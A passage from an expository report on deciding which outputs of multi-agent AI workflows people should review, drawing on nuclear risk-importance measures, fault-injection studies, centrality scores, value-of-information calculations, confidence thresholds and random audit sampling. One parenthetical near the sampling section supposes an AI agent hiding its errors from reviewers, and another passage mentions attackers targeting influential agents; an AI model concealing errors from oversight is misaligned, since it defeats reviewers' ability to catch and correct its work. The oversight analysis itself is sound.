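The graph and the error rates are identical in the two versions, so the choice between D and A1 depends on where the losses fall. Yu and colleagues build the same distinction into their model of how errors spread. They calculate an error's effect by multiplying three matrices, which represent where the error enters, how it travels, and which outputs count as the result. Changing only the last matrix can change which agent's errors matter most.

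### Nuclear inspectors and the same formula

Engineers who inspect nuclear plants faced a similar choice decades earlier, since they can't examine every weld. In *Feasibility of Developing Risk-Based Rankings of Pressure Boundary Systems for Inservice Inspection*, Vo, Smith and colleagues (1994) ranked the piping systems of eight American plants. For each system, they took the estimated frequency of reactor core damage if the system failed and subtracted the frequency if it worked perfectly. This difference corresponds to L₁ − L₀ and is called the *Birnbaum importance*, a measure Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s. They multiplied the difference by the probability that the system's pipes fail. The product is the value of a perfect inspection, because the formula doesn't include a catch rate.

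Including the probability of pipe failure changed the ranking. In pressurised-water reactors, the steam generators rose from among the least important systems by Birnbaum importance to the middle of the ranking, while the reactor coolant system fell from the middle to near the bottom.

However, Vo and colleagues did not fully trust the product, so they first ranked systems by Birnbaum importance and then let the product raise a system's priority but never lower it. A system whose failure would be disastrous therefore keeps its place even if its pipes have rarely failed. This leads to more inspections than the formula alone would justify, but it protects against underestimated failure probabilities. A team that has reviewed 20 plans and found no errors has the same reason for caution, because its estimate of the error rate may also be too low.

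The nuclear literature also explains why dependents seem so important. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) define two measures. *Risk reduction worth* is how much the risk would fall if a component were perfect, and they recommend it for choosing improvements. *Risk achievement worth* is how much the risk would rise if the component failed, and they recommend it for deciding what to keep reliable. Vo and colleagues show that the two add up to the Birnbaum importance when both are measured as differences.

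In version one of the example, the expected loss without any review is 9.48. If either the plan or the dataset were certainly wrong, the expected loss would rise by 20.52 to 30. A faulty A1 would add only 6.84, so by this measure the plan and the dataset each matter three times as much as an analysis. But a perfect review of the plan reduces the expected loss by only 1.08, because the plan is probably right. The rise in loss is a good guide to which outputs to produce carefully, with a stronger model or more time, but the reduction from review is a better guide to which finished outputs to review.

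The two measures can also disagree when outputs back each other up. Suppose two agents independently work out the same figure, with error rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and a later step always picks the right figure if either agent produced it. An error by one agent then does damage only when the other is also wrong, which happens 40 percent of the time for the more reliable agent's errors and 20 percent for the less reliable agent's. The more reliable agent therefore has twice the Birnbaum importance. Multiplying each agent's importance by its error rate gives 0.08 for both, so reviewing either output is equally valuable and the team should check whichever takes less effort to review.

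### Planting faults in agent workflows

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on this question with language models in *Sherlock*. They planted faults in one step of a workflow at a time and measured the effect on the final answer, to find which steps most need a verifier. Checking every step was too slow and expensive, since a single verifier could take up to 28.9 times as long as the step it checked and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

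Ro and colleagues used three types of fault. They took the fault frequencies from the study behind MAST, which classified the failures in a large set of agent runs. They left out verification failures and control-flow failures, such as endlessly repeated steps, and rescaled the remaining frequencies.

| Type of fault | What the researchers changed | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural deviation | The step's instructions | 28.63% |
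| Context loss | Some or all of the history from earlier steps, which they removed | 18.68% |
| Execution fault | The step's output, which they replaced with a wrong or inconsistent one | 52.69% |

For each test they first ran the workflow normally and recorded the final answer y. They then chose a step n, drew a fault at random from this mixture, reran everything downstream and recorded the new answer y′. The *vulnerability* of the step is the average drop in accuracy:

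vulnerability(n) = average over faults of Δ(y, y′),

where Δ is the change in the task's accuracy score. To avoid confusing the effect of a fault with ordinary variation between runs, they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most likely next word every time. A planning model generated the workflows for tasks in reasoning, mathematics and programming. In total, the experiment covered more than 100 different graphs and more than 15,000 runs.

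The last step was the most vulnerable, followed by the first and then the middle steps. Ro and colleagues explain that later steps often correct mistakes made in the middle, but no step follows the last one to correct its mistakes. The first step is vulnerable even though many steps follow it, because a misreading of the task can carry through all of them. Steps with higher fan-in were more vulnerable, while fan-out had little or no correlation with vulnerability.

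Ro and colleagues derived a rule from these results: verify the last step, then the first, then the intermediate steps in descending order of fan-in, until the budget runs out. The rule uses only a step's place in the graph, so it also works for a workflow that a model has just created. They compared it with placing verifiers at random and with spacing them evenly, using the same method of choosing verifiers each time. Their rule consistently reached higher accuracy with a smaller budget.

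This test was fairly easy to pass, since neither alternative uses any information about which steps matter. It did not include a rule based on dependents. Ro and colleagues had also used two of the three sets of tasks to derive their rule, so it is less clear how well the rule would transfer to other work.

*Sherlock* also reports an average accuracy gain of 18.3 percent over running without verification. That gain doesn't measure the benefit of good placement alone, because the system also includes a trained model that picks a suitable type of verifier for each step. The verifiers were language models, and the main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might repair more of the errors in the middle of a workflow. Human reviewers also differ from model verifiers in the time they need, since a final report may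 take them a day to check while the plan takes ten minutes.

Another limitation is that vulnerability measures how much harm a fault would do, not how often faults occur. Each step received the same mixture of faults, so a final step that only formats the answer could score highly even if it almost never fails. Vulnerability is close to what Vesely and colleagues call risk achievement worth. To get the value of reviewing a step, one would have to multiply the step's vulnerability by its error rate and by the catch rate.

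In the five-output example, the rule would put one of the analyses first, which is the best choice for the combined report but not for the separate analyses. It would put the plan second, although the plan is the least valuable output to review in either version. The workflows in *Sherlock* each led to one final answer, so they are more like the combined report.

### Why errors at hubs spread further but may not matter more

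The finding that fan-out hardly matters seems to conflict with experiments by Xie and colleagues. In those experiments, an error planted in a supervisor, which is a *hub* (a node with many connections), reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached at most 16 percent of them.

The likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents adopted the error, and Ro and colleagues checked whether one final answer was wrong. An error that spreads to ten agents counts ten times in the first measure and at most once in the second. This is an inference, since neither group compared both outcomes for the same planted errors. If it is right, counting the agents that adopted an error suits a system with many separate deliverables, and checking the final answer suits a system with one.

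Even with a single final answer, fan-out can raise or lower the chance that an error in an output makes that answer wrong, depending on how the branches are combined. Suppose the error spoils each branch independently with probability 0.25. With one branch, the final answer is wrong 25 percent of the time. With three branches that must all be right, it is wrong 58 percent of the time. If the answer is instead set by a majority of the three branches, it is wrong 16 percent of the time. A set of workflows that mixes these arrangements could easily show no overall correlation between fan-out and damage.

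The supervisors in the experiments also did more than send instructions to many workers. A supervisor collects the workers' reports, which gives it a high fan-in, and it often writes the final answer. The rule from *Sherlock* would therefore favour checking a supervisor's last output, even though it gives no weight to fan-out. In one setting, Xie and colleagues' own defence similarly reserves its most thorough checks for uncertain claims from agents that combine, summarise or decide.

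An error that spreads widely can still seriously harm a single answer, as happened when Yu and colleagues planted one in the input that all agents shared. This suggests checking whether every route to a deliverable passes through an output, rather than counting how many outputs use it. In a workflow with one first step and one last step, every route passes through both, while a middle step often lies on only some routes. Steps where branches merge are also more likely to lie on every route, and few steps remain after them to repair a mistake. This would explain most of the pattern in *Sherlock*, although Ro and colleagues did not test it.

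An output is not necessarily the best place to intervene just because everything else depends on it. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues gave question-answering agents extra documents. They compared giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow with giving them to one agent, chosen by the same method that had selected which agent to restore in their repair experiment. Helping the one chosen agent gave higher accuracy on all three models and used less text. Supplying documents is different from reviewing outputs, but the result fits the formula, in which help is worth more where an agent is likely to go wrong by itself.

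### Centrality scores as cheap substitutes

Ranking outputs by their position in the graph alone does not require error rates or losses, which are hard to estimate. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, call this kind of measure *structural importance* and distinguish it from *reliability importance*, which also uses the reliability of each component. They recommend structural importance when those reliabilities are unknown. A count of dependents is one structural measure. Network science offers many others, called *centrality* measures.

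The simplest measure is *degree*, the number of links a node has. *Betweenness* measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, and *closeness* measures how few steps separate it from the rest of the network. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a system that defends groups of agents against attacks, puts all three on comparable scales, adds them up, and audits a fixed share of the agents with the highest totals. *PageRank*, which Google developed to rank web pages, scores each node by the share of time someone would spend there if they followed links at random and occasionally jumped to a random node.

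PageRank depends heavily on the direction of the links in a task graph. It favours outputs near the end and those with high fan-in when it follows the edges from each output to those that use it, and outputs that much else depends on when it follows them backwards. The next table compares the two rankings for the five-output example, using the usual 15 percent probability of a random jump. The three analyses always tie, so A stands for any of them.

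| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Number of dependents | P, D, A |
| Fan-out | D, P, A |
| PageRank, following the edges | D, A, P |
| PageRank, following the edges backwards | P, D, A |
| Sum of three centralities, ignoring direction | D, then P and A tied |
| Value of review, separate analyses | D, A, P |
| Value of review, combined report | A, D, P |

PageRank run along the edges gives the correct order for the separate analyses, but only by coincidence. If D's error rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, an analysis would become the best output to review, but the PageRank scores would not change. The sum of the three centralities can't distinguish the plan, P, from an analysis, because without edge directions the graph is a star with D at the center and P and the analyses as its points.

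A different centrality measure can't solve this problem. The two versions of the example have the same edges, so any score based only on the edges gives both the same ranking. The correct rankings differ, so the score must be wrong for at least one version. Adding the combined report as a sixth node would make the two graphs different, but we still couldn't tell from the edges whether one faulty analysis ruins the report or only weakens it.

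Centrality is an imperfect guide even to how far something spreads. *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010) found that the best spreaders in real social networks were the people in the network's core, not necessarily those with the most connections or the highest betweenness. The core is the most densely connected group, left after repeatedly removing everyone with only one remaining connection, then everyone with two, and so on. The review *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) gives the example of two hubs with the same number of connections that cause outbreaks of very different sizes because one is in the core and the other is at the edge.

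This finding may not carry over to task graphs, which often have no dense core. In the five-output example, the procedure removes every output in its first round, so it ranks them all equally. Social contagion is also more like the agents that talk in rounds than like outputs that other agents use once.

Ranking by centrality makes most sense when error rates are similar across outputs, reviewers catch errors about equally well everywhere, and losses are spread fairly evenly. It is also better justified in *MAS-Shield*'s setting, because ordinary errors occur wherever the work is difficult, but an attacker can choose which agent to attack and will probably prefer an influential one. Faults are then more likely where they would do more damage, so ranking by influence partly accounts for both likelihood and damage.

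A better substitute includes the value of the deliverables. Economists who study financial crises already use such a score. *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) describes DebtRank, which estimates the share of a banking system's economic value that one bank's failure would put at risk. The calculation weights each bank by its economic value and each link by how badly one bank's distress would hurt another, then follows the distress through the network. DebtRank leaves out the failing bank's own loss. Anyone adapting it to task graphs has to add that loss back, or every final deliverable will score zero, as it does in a count of dependents.

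The corresponding shortcut for review is to multiply the output's error rate, the catch rate, and the total worth of the deliverables that an error in the output would spoil. If errors don't always spread, the shortcut first multiplies each deliverable's worth by the probability that the error reaches it. In the example, the shortcut puts the outputs in the correct order in both cases. With separate analyses, it gives 3 for D, 2 for A1 and 1.5 for P. With a combined report, it gives 6 for A1, 3 for D and 1.5 for P.

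The shortcut's values are too high because it ignores the chance that something else would have spoiled the same deliverables. In the combined report, it values reviewing A1 at 6, but the true value is 3.28. This can reverse the order of two outputs whose values are close. With separate analyses, D and A1 switch places when D's error rate is 7.7 percent, but the shortcut puts the switch at 6.7 percent. The approximation improves as errors become rarer, and an uncertainty of several percentage points in an error rate is likely to matter more than this one-point discrepancy.

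A rough count of dependents can be enough when some outputs have far more than others. In the Bun port, 1,448 files followed the same translation guide. Suppose the guide had only a 1 percent chance of containing a mistake, while every translated file was certain to contain one. If each faulty file does about the same harm and the guide takes no longer to review than a file, the guide would still deserve review before any single file if its mistake would spread to more than 100 files.

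## When is a reviewer's verdict worth its cost?

A verdict is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change what people do with the output and the change saves more than the review costs. The formula in the previous section leaves this out. It assumes people use every unreviewed output and that a reviewer repairs every error they find. In practice, a team can withhold an output it doesn't trust, and a reviewer may have time only to call the output right or wrong.

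Decision theorists define a verdict's *value of information* as how much better, on average, the best decision is with the verdict than without it. Even a careful reviewer's verdict has zero value if the team would do the same thing whatever the reviewer concluded.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives a short history of how the value of information has been measured. In 1959, Schlaifer measured it as an expected gain in money. In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it as a gain in expected utility, which accounts for attitudes to risk. In the mid-1960s, Howard measured it as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn the answer.

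The *expected value of perfect information* is the value of a verdict that is always right, and the *expected value of imperfect information* is the value of one that may be wrong. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the first as an upper limit on what any investigation is worth. We can therefore quickly rule out any review that would not be worth its cost even if its verdict were always right.

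### Using, withholding or repairing an output

Suppose that using a wrong output costs 50, and that withholding an output costs 3 whether it is right or wrong, because someone has to do without it. Let p be the probability that it is wrong. Without a review, using the output costs 50p on average and withholding it costs 3, so the team should use it if p is below 6 percent and withhold it if p is above. With a perfect verdict, the team withholds only the wrong outputs, at an average cost of 3p. The expected value of perfect information is therefore

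min(50p, 3) − 3p,

which is 47p below 6 percent and 3(1 − p) above it.

The table adds two other reviewers. One catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of correct outputs (*false alarms*). The other never makes a mistake and also repairs every error at no extra cost.

| Probability of an error | Best choice without a review | Value of a perfect verdict | Value of an imperfect verdict | Value of a perfect verdict with repair |
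|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Use | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 6% | Either | 2.82 | 1.97 | 3.00 |
| 10% | Withhold | 2.70 | 1.49 | 3.00 |
| 50% | Withhold | 1.50 | 0 | 3.00 |

A perfect verdict is most valuable when the output has a 6 percent chance of being faulty, the point at which using it and withholding it are equally good. At 50 percent the verdict is hardest to predict, but the team would withhold the output even without a review. The review then saves 3 in the half of cases where the output is sound, and nothing in the other half.

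The imperfect verdict loses its value much sooner. If half of all outputs are wrong, an output this reviewer approves still has an 18 percent chance of being wrong. That is three times the level at which withholding becomes better, so the team would withhold the output whatever the verdict. This reviewer is useful only when p is between about 0.8 and 22 percent. Below that range, so many rejections are false alarms that the team would do better to use even the rejected outputs.

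When the reviewer can also repair outputs, the value of reviewing one that is probably wrong rises to 3 and stays there, because the reviewer turns an output that nobody would have used into a usable one. The previous section's formula would give 25 at an error probability of 50 percent, which is far too high because the team would not have used such an output without a review.

However, people who know the right answer don't always supply it. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people took part in 79 sessions with a planning agent, playing an operator who knew facts the agent lacked. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43 percent of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A team that relies on reviewers for corrections may therefore have to ask for them explicitly.

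None of the values in the table exceeds 3, the loss from withholding an output. This limit also applies to outputs with more dependents. If the loss from using a wrong output were 500 instead of 50, a perfect verdict at an error probability of 2 percent would be worth 2.94 instead of 0.94, but no verdict could be worth more than 3. Reviews of plans and shared datasets are valuable because withholding these outputs also causes a large loss, since everything built on them has to wait. If an agent can easily redo a plan with a better model, the limit stays low and there is less reason to spend human time on it.

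All these figures are expected losses, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a sure loss of 10. Many organisations would pay more than 10 to avoid that gamble, which matters when several teams compete for the same reviewers. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of two departments that are equally averse to risk. At one level of risk aversion, the first department would pay about $460 for its information and the second about $620, but the first gains more expected utility. Teams that report value as utility can therefore send reviewers to the wrong place, and reporting it as a sum of money avoids this.

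### Uncertain outputs and confidence thresholds

*Active learning* is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. A common method, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the examples whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. If the label is "right" or "wrong", these are the examples with a predicted probability of being right near 50 percent. This method suits active learning because the goal is to improve the model, not to use the examples themselves, and a label the model could have predicted improves it little.

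Uncertainty sampling works poorly in the example above when applied to choosing which outputs people should check before use. If a review costs 2, the method would select an output that is wrong half the time, where a verdict is worth 1.50, and skip an output that is wrong 6 percent of the time, where a verdict is worth 2.82.

Another common method is *deferral*, in which a system acts alone when its confidence is above some threshold and hands the case to a person when it is below. Suppose a perfect verdict costs 1 and an output has probability p of being wrong. The verdict is worth buying when the expected loss from using the output unreviewed, 47p, and the expected loss from discarding it, 3(1 − p), are both above 1. This holds when p is between 2.1 and 66.7 percent, so the best policy needs two thresholds. The team uses outputs below the lower threshold and discards those above the upper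 one, in both cases without review. If the reviewer can also repair errors, the upper threshold disappears and simple deferral is the best policy.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong output costs 500, review becomes worthwhile at an error probability of 0.2 percent, so the system should defer to a reviewer unless its confidence is at least 99.8 percent, rather than 97.9 percent. A single threshold for a whole task graph will usually be too lax for the plan and too strict for a minor appendix.

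Deferral also needs *calibrated* confidence, meaning that outputs given 98 percent confidence are right 98 percent of the time. Suppose a model reports 98.5 percent confidence in a group of outputs and 10 percent of them are wrong. The rule lets them through unreviewed, at an average loss of 5 each. With review, the average loss would have been 1.3, including the review itself. If the model overstates its confidence everywhere by a similar amount, the team can compensate with a higher threshold. But if it is 98.5 percent confident both in sums that are wrong 1 percent of the time and in legal citations that are wrong 19 percent of the time, no threshold can separate them.

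In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace thresholds with an explicit calculation for agents that decide whether to ask a user another question or act on what they know. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the action with the highest expected utility. For each possible question, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities for each answer, and calculates how much better its best action would become on average. It asks the question with the largest gain if that gain exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

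Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal from 100 candidates, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations with doctors, recommending a flight, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal. At the same cost per question, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a confidence-threshold method would have stopped. The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This comparison favours the alternatives, because the researchers picked each one's best setting after seeing the results.

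Thresholds were hard to set in advance. In the game that mixes animals and diseases, the best alternative for Gemini changed with the cost of a question.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its average utility | Utility with the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
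| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the agent did worse than one that never asks. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average, so this one probably overestimated how much it would learn. Its confidence was reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. A value-of-information rule accounts for differences in stakes and costs, but it uses the same probabilities as a threshold and doesn't correct bad ones. The experiments also assign a fixed cost to each question, while a real person's patience may run out.

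### Choosing what to ask a person

If a calculation can identify useful questions, it is natural to ask whether agents do so unaided. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or blending sweets, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. For each fact, an optimisation program works out whether it changes the best plan. In the sweet-making task, learning today's true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend remains the best one, so there is no point in asking about it. Learning the price of maltose changes the blend. (Their measure is the largest loss that ignorance could cause, rather than the average one, so it doesn't need probabilities.)

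To test whether agents can tell useful facts from useless ones, Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that don't change the best plan. Excluding one model that hardly asked anything, the agents uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the important facts and 32 to 41 percent of the unimportant ones. On the large tasks, this preference for important facts disappeared, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37 percent of the important facts despite asking about 11 questions per task. When the agents had all the facts from the start, their plans were usually workable, so their main difficulty was knowing what to ask. An agent that picks which of its own outputs a person should review faces a similar problem and may choose just as badly.

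Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, choose the questions with statistics from past cases instead. They studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the task was to decide which aspects to ask a human about so as to predict the average score from the paper's reviewers. Under a linear model, the value of asking about a single aspect is roughly

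β² · Var(H⊥),

where H⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the model's scores don't already predict, Var is its variance across papers, and β measures how strongly it affects the final score. If the language model always rates clarity too generously but puts papers in the right order, H⊥ is close to zero and a human opinion on clarity adds almost nothing. Disagreement between person and machine is therefore not enough to make a question worthwhile.

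Three human judgments combined with the language model's ten scores did about as well as human judgments on all ten aspects. With GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 points for the combination and 0.481 for the ten human judgments. The language model's scores alone had an error of about 0.70. The ten human judgments were slightly easier to match because they were not combined with the model's scores.

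Other ways of choosing aspects worked badly. Asking about the two aspects where the model predicted the most disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule's, and ranking aspects by β alone was often worse than choosing at random. But the rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: the strength of the evidence, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three would have done equally well, so the calculation was useful only for finding the list.

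Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract human judgments from existing reviews rather than collecting new ones. The same reviews supplied the scores to be predicted. When they used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89 to 95 percent of the improvement that all ten gave. They make no claim about time saved, since someone has to read the paper before judging even one aspect. Similarly, most of the effort of reviewing a 50,000-row dataset may go into understanding it.

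The rule also never selected ethics, because under 4 percent of the reviews mentioned it and the judgments hardly varied. A rare but serious problem can look unimportant in past data for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such aspects to a person, which added one question and made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Reviews that pay off later

A verdict that comes too late for the current output can still improve later decisions. In the five-output example with separate analyses, whether to review the dataset D or the analysis A1 depends on whether D's error rate is above 7.7 percent. Suppose a team does many such jobs, reviews one output in each, and thinks D's error rate is equally likely to be 5 or 10 percent.

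| D's error rate | Value of reviewing D | Value of reviewing A1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 1.71 |
| Average | 1.71 | 1.76 |

If the team can't find out the rate, it should review A1, which averts 1.76 per job on average. If it knew the rate, it could always choose the better output to review and avert 2.04. Knowing the rate is therefore worth about 0.28 per job, or 28 over a hundred jobs. To learn it, the team has to review D for a while, which averts only 0.05 less per job than reviewing A1. The team may need dozens of these reviews to tell the two possible rates apart, but it would lose little by doing them.

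Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *JOVE*, apply this idea to task graphs. A planning model splits a question into subtasks, and for each one their system decides which of several language models should do the work and whether to pay for a check of the result. The check's verdict, "right" or "wrong", only updates an estimate of how good that model is at similar subtasks, and never changes the answer to the current question. If the system already knew how good every model was, the best number of checks would be zero.

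For every pairing of a subtask with a model, JOVE computes the score

(Q + v · k · I) / n − λ · (cost of running the model + v · cost of a check),

where v is 1 if it checks the output and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of subtasks. Q is an optimistic estimate of the model's chance of being right, which gives models with a short record an opportunity to prove themselves. I is the *information gain* from a check, and k sets how much weight it gets. λ is a price on spending that rises when the system goes over its long-term budget and falls when it is under. JOVE then picks the combination with the highest total that should also meet a deadline. It checks an output when k · I / n is at least λ times the cost of the check.

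The information gain is

I = ½ · log(1 + u²),

where u measures how poorly past checks cover this kind of subtask and model. Each subtask and model has a description in the form of a list of numbers. If that list has length 1 as a vector and no past check resembles it, u² is 1 and the gain is 0.35. After one check of an identical case, the gain falls to 0.20, and after nine it is 0.05. Novel cases therefore get checks and familiar ones don't. The bonus can also lead the system to pick a slightly worse-looking model because it would learn more from checking it.

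JOVE averaged 49.5 percent accuracy on four sets of reasoning questions. Three methods of prompting a single mid-sized model were similarly accurate or slightly worse, cost 3.7 to 16.3 times as much and took 8.3 to 17 times as long. Most of the benefit probably comes from splitting up questions and choosing models well, so this comparison shows little about which outputs to check. Zhang and colleagues tested that choice on one set of 125 questions by comparing JOVE with a version that checks outputs at random. JOVE reached 49.3 percent accuracy. The random version reached 33.6 percent when it checked a fifth of the outputs, 42.3 percent when it checked four-fifths and 38.5 percent when it checked everything. Too few checks provide too little information about the models, and too many use up money that could have paid for better ones. The random version also lacked the bonus that JOVE uses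 when choosing models, so better choices of what to check don't account for all of the seven-point gap between JOVE and the best random result.

A large language model did the checking in these experiments, although the method would also work with human reviewers. When the model had checked five outputs and approved them all, the final answer was right 87.3 percent of the time, so some of its labels were wrong or the subtasks didn't fully cover the question.

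JOVE's rule for choosing checks is nearly the opposite of the previous section's. It ignores how likely an output is to be wrong and how many others depend on it, and it uses the graph's edges only to meet the deadline. This is reasonable when checks can't change the current answer. But a human reviewer who finds an error will normally want it fixed, so the full value of a review is the loss it averts now plus the value of what is learned from it. The value of learning is largest at the start of a long series of similar jobs and zero on the last one.

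*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models reviews that do both and also train the reviewer. Four cases arrive each period, and each needs correct outputs from three independent stages, but there is only time to review one stage of one case. The AI at each stage starts with an error rate of 40 percent, and the specialist who reviews it can initially correct 40 percent of its errors. Every review has a 25 percent chance of making the specialist more skilled. A successful correction also has an 80 percent chance of improving the AI for all later cases. Over time, the AI's error rate can fall to 10 percent and the specialist's correction rate can rise to 90 percent.

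Each review counts as a loss of 0.083 of a completed case. The first review completes an otherwise successful case with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.058, so a manager who considered only the immediate benefit would never start reviewing. Over 30 periods, with later results discounted by 3 percent a period, that manager would complete about 17.3 cases. The best policy completes 29.2 after subtracting the losses from reviews.

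Choosing well which stage to review adds less than reviewing at all, but the gain is still useful. Assigning reviews to stages at random completes 26.3 cases, and the best schedule fixed in advance completes 26.6. The best policy completes 2.5 more than the fixed schedule because it responds to which AI has actually improved. Heydari found a simple rule that does almost exactly as well: review the stage with the least accurate AI, break ties in favour of the more skilled specialist, and stop once every AI has reached its best level. In the last period, only the immediate benefit counts. Nearly all the advantage over the fixed schedule depends on the AIs learning from corrections, since it fell to less than 0.001 cases when Heydari let only the specialists learn.

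The model assumes that everyone knows each AI's current error rate and that nobody's skills decline. If corrections don't feed back into the agents' instructions or training, most of the extra benefit disappears.

### Estimating error rates from a random sample

Reviews that people aim at suspicious outputs give a distorted picture of the error rate. A small random sample corrects this if the team knows how likely each output was to be chosen. Let πᵢ be the probability of choosing output i for review, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated number of errors is

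Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs.

A reviewed output that had a 1 in 30 chance of review counts 30 times, because it stands for about 30 outputs like it. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. Output i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so on average it adds yᵢ, its contribution to the true total.

Suppose a verifier has flagged 100 of 1,000 outputs as suspicious. The team reviews 50 of the flagged outputs, chosen at random, and 30 of the other 900. It finds 20 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw error rate among the reviewed outputs is 21 in 80, or 26 percent. The weighted estimate is 20 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 70 errors, or 7 percent of all 1,000 outputs. If the team had reviewed only flagged outputs, it would have known about roughly 40 errors and missed the other 30.

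Lowering the bias makes the estimate less certain. The single error found in the second group accounts for 30 of the 70 estimated errors. If the team had found none there, the estimate would have been 4 percent, and with two it would have been 10 percent. The standard error is about three percentage points, nearly all of it from the unflagged outputs, so the way to reduce it is to review more of them.

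The method fails for any output that had no chance of review. A team that reviews only the 80 riskiest outputs can't correct its estimate afterwards by reweighting. A team using the method also has to record the selection probabilities when it chooses outputs, because they are hard to reconstruct later. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of the errors in each group and raise no false alarms, dividing the 7 percent by 0.8 corrects it to 8.75 percent.

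Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random fraction of cases for a similar reason: the AI may make the same mistake on many cases, in aspects that the rule never sends to a person. Such audits also supply fresh data for the rule. (An agent can't predict a random review either, which may discourage it from hiding errors.)

### Running a cheap verifier first

A verifier splits outputs into a group that is more likely to be wrong and one that is less likely, which can make a human verdict on an output more or less valuable. Suppose a verifier flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of sound ones, and the human verdict that follows is always correct. As before, the loss is 50 for using a wrong output and 3 for withholding one.

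| Probability of an error before the verifier runs | Value of a human verdict before | Probability of an error if flagged | Value of a human verdict if flagged | Probability of an error if passed | Value of a human verdict if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 14% | 2.58 | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| 6% | 2.82 | 34% | 1.99 | 1.4% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 89% | 0.33 | 18% | 2.45 |

Suppose again that a human verdict costs 1. For outputs with a 2 percent chance of error, no review is worthwhile without the verifier, but with it the team should review the 11 percent that it flags. At a 6 percent chance of error, the team should review only the flagged outputs instead of all of them. This reduces human reviews by 86 percent and leaves the team better off by about 0.3 per output, if running the verifier costs nothing.

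At 50 percent, the advice reverses, and the reviewer should read the outputs the verifier passed. The flagged outputs are almost certainly wrong, so the team can throw them away unread. The passed ones are worth saving but too unreliable to use unchecked. This holds only for a reviewer who gives verdicts, because one who repairs errors adds 3 to an output in either group.

A human verdict loses most of its value when the verifier finds the same errors a person would. At 6 percent, the verdict is worth 2.82 before the verifier runs and 0.85 afterwards, averaged over flagged and passed outputs. A better verifier would lower the second value further. Human time is then more useful on problems the verifier can't detect, such as a dataset that answers the wrong question.

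Several lightweight checks can also run in sequence. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that must pass several tests, such as numerical consistency and sound logic, some of which use more of the budget than others. Failing one test is enough to rule out an answer, so the lighter tests can remove many bad answers before a more demanding one runs. Approving an answer requires evidence on every test. The paper's algorithm aims to approve as many answers as possible within the budget, so it favours those that look likely to use the least of it. The number of runs needed to be sure about a test grows with the inverse square of the distance between the answer's average score and the pass mark, so an answer half as far above the mark needs four times as many runs.

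That calculation doesn't apply to human reviewers because it assumes that repeating a test gives fresh evidence. A reviewer who rereads the same output will mostly repeat the first verdict. The method also counts every approved answer equally, so it could use the whole budget on easy, unimportant outputs while a borderline plan that everything depends on goes unresolved.

A verifier's verdict can also influence the reviewer who reads it. Tan and colleagues advise asking for the human judgment before showing the AI's reasoning. A team can do this and still save time by sending the reviewer the outputs the verifier flagged, mixed with some it passed, without labeling which are which.

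## How should a whole set of outputs be chosen for review?

Choosing the outputs that are each most valuable to review alone can waste reviews, because two reviews may find the same errors. Suppose agents produce a sales table and a cost table, then draw two charts of profit from both. Each table may contain two errors, each with an expected loss of 10. Both charts show the effects of the same sales error and the same cost error, so a reviewer would find those two errors by reading either chart. The charts also share a possible labelling mistake with an expected loss of 1. Whoever finds an error fixes it everywhere.

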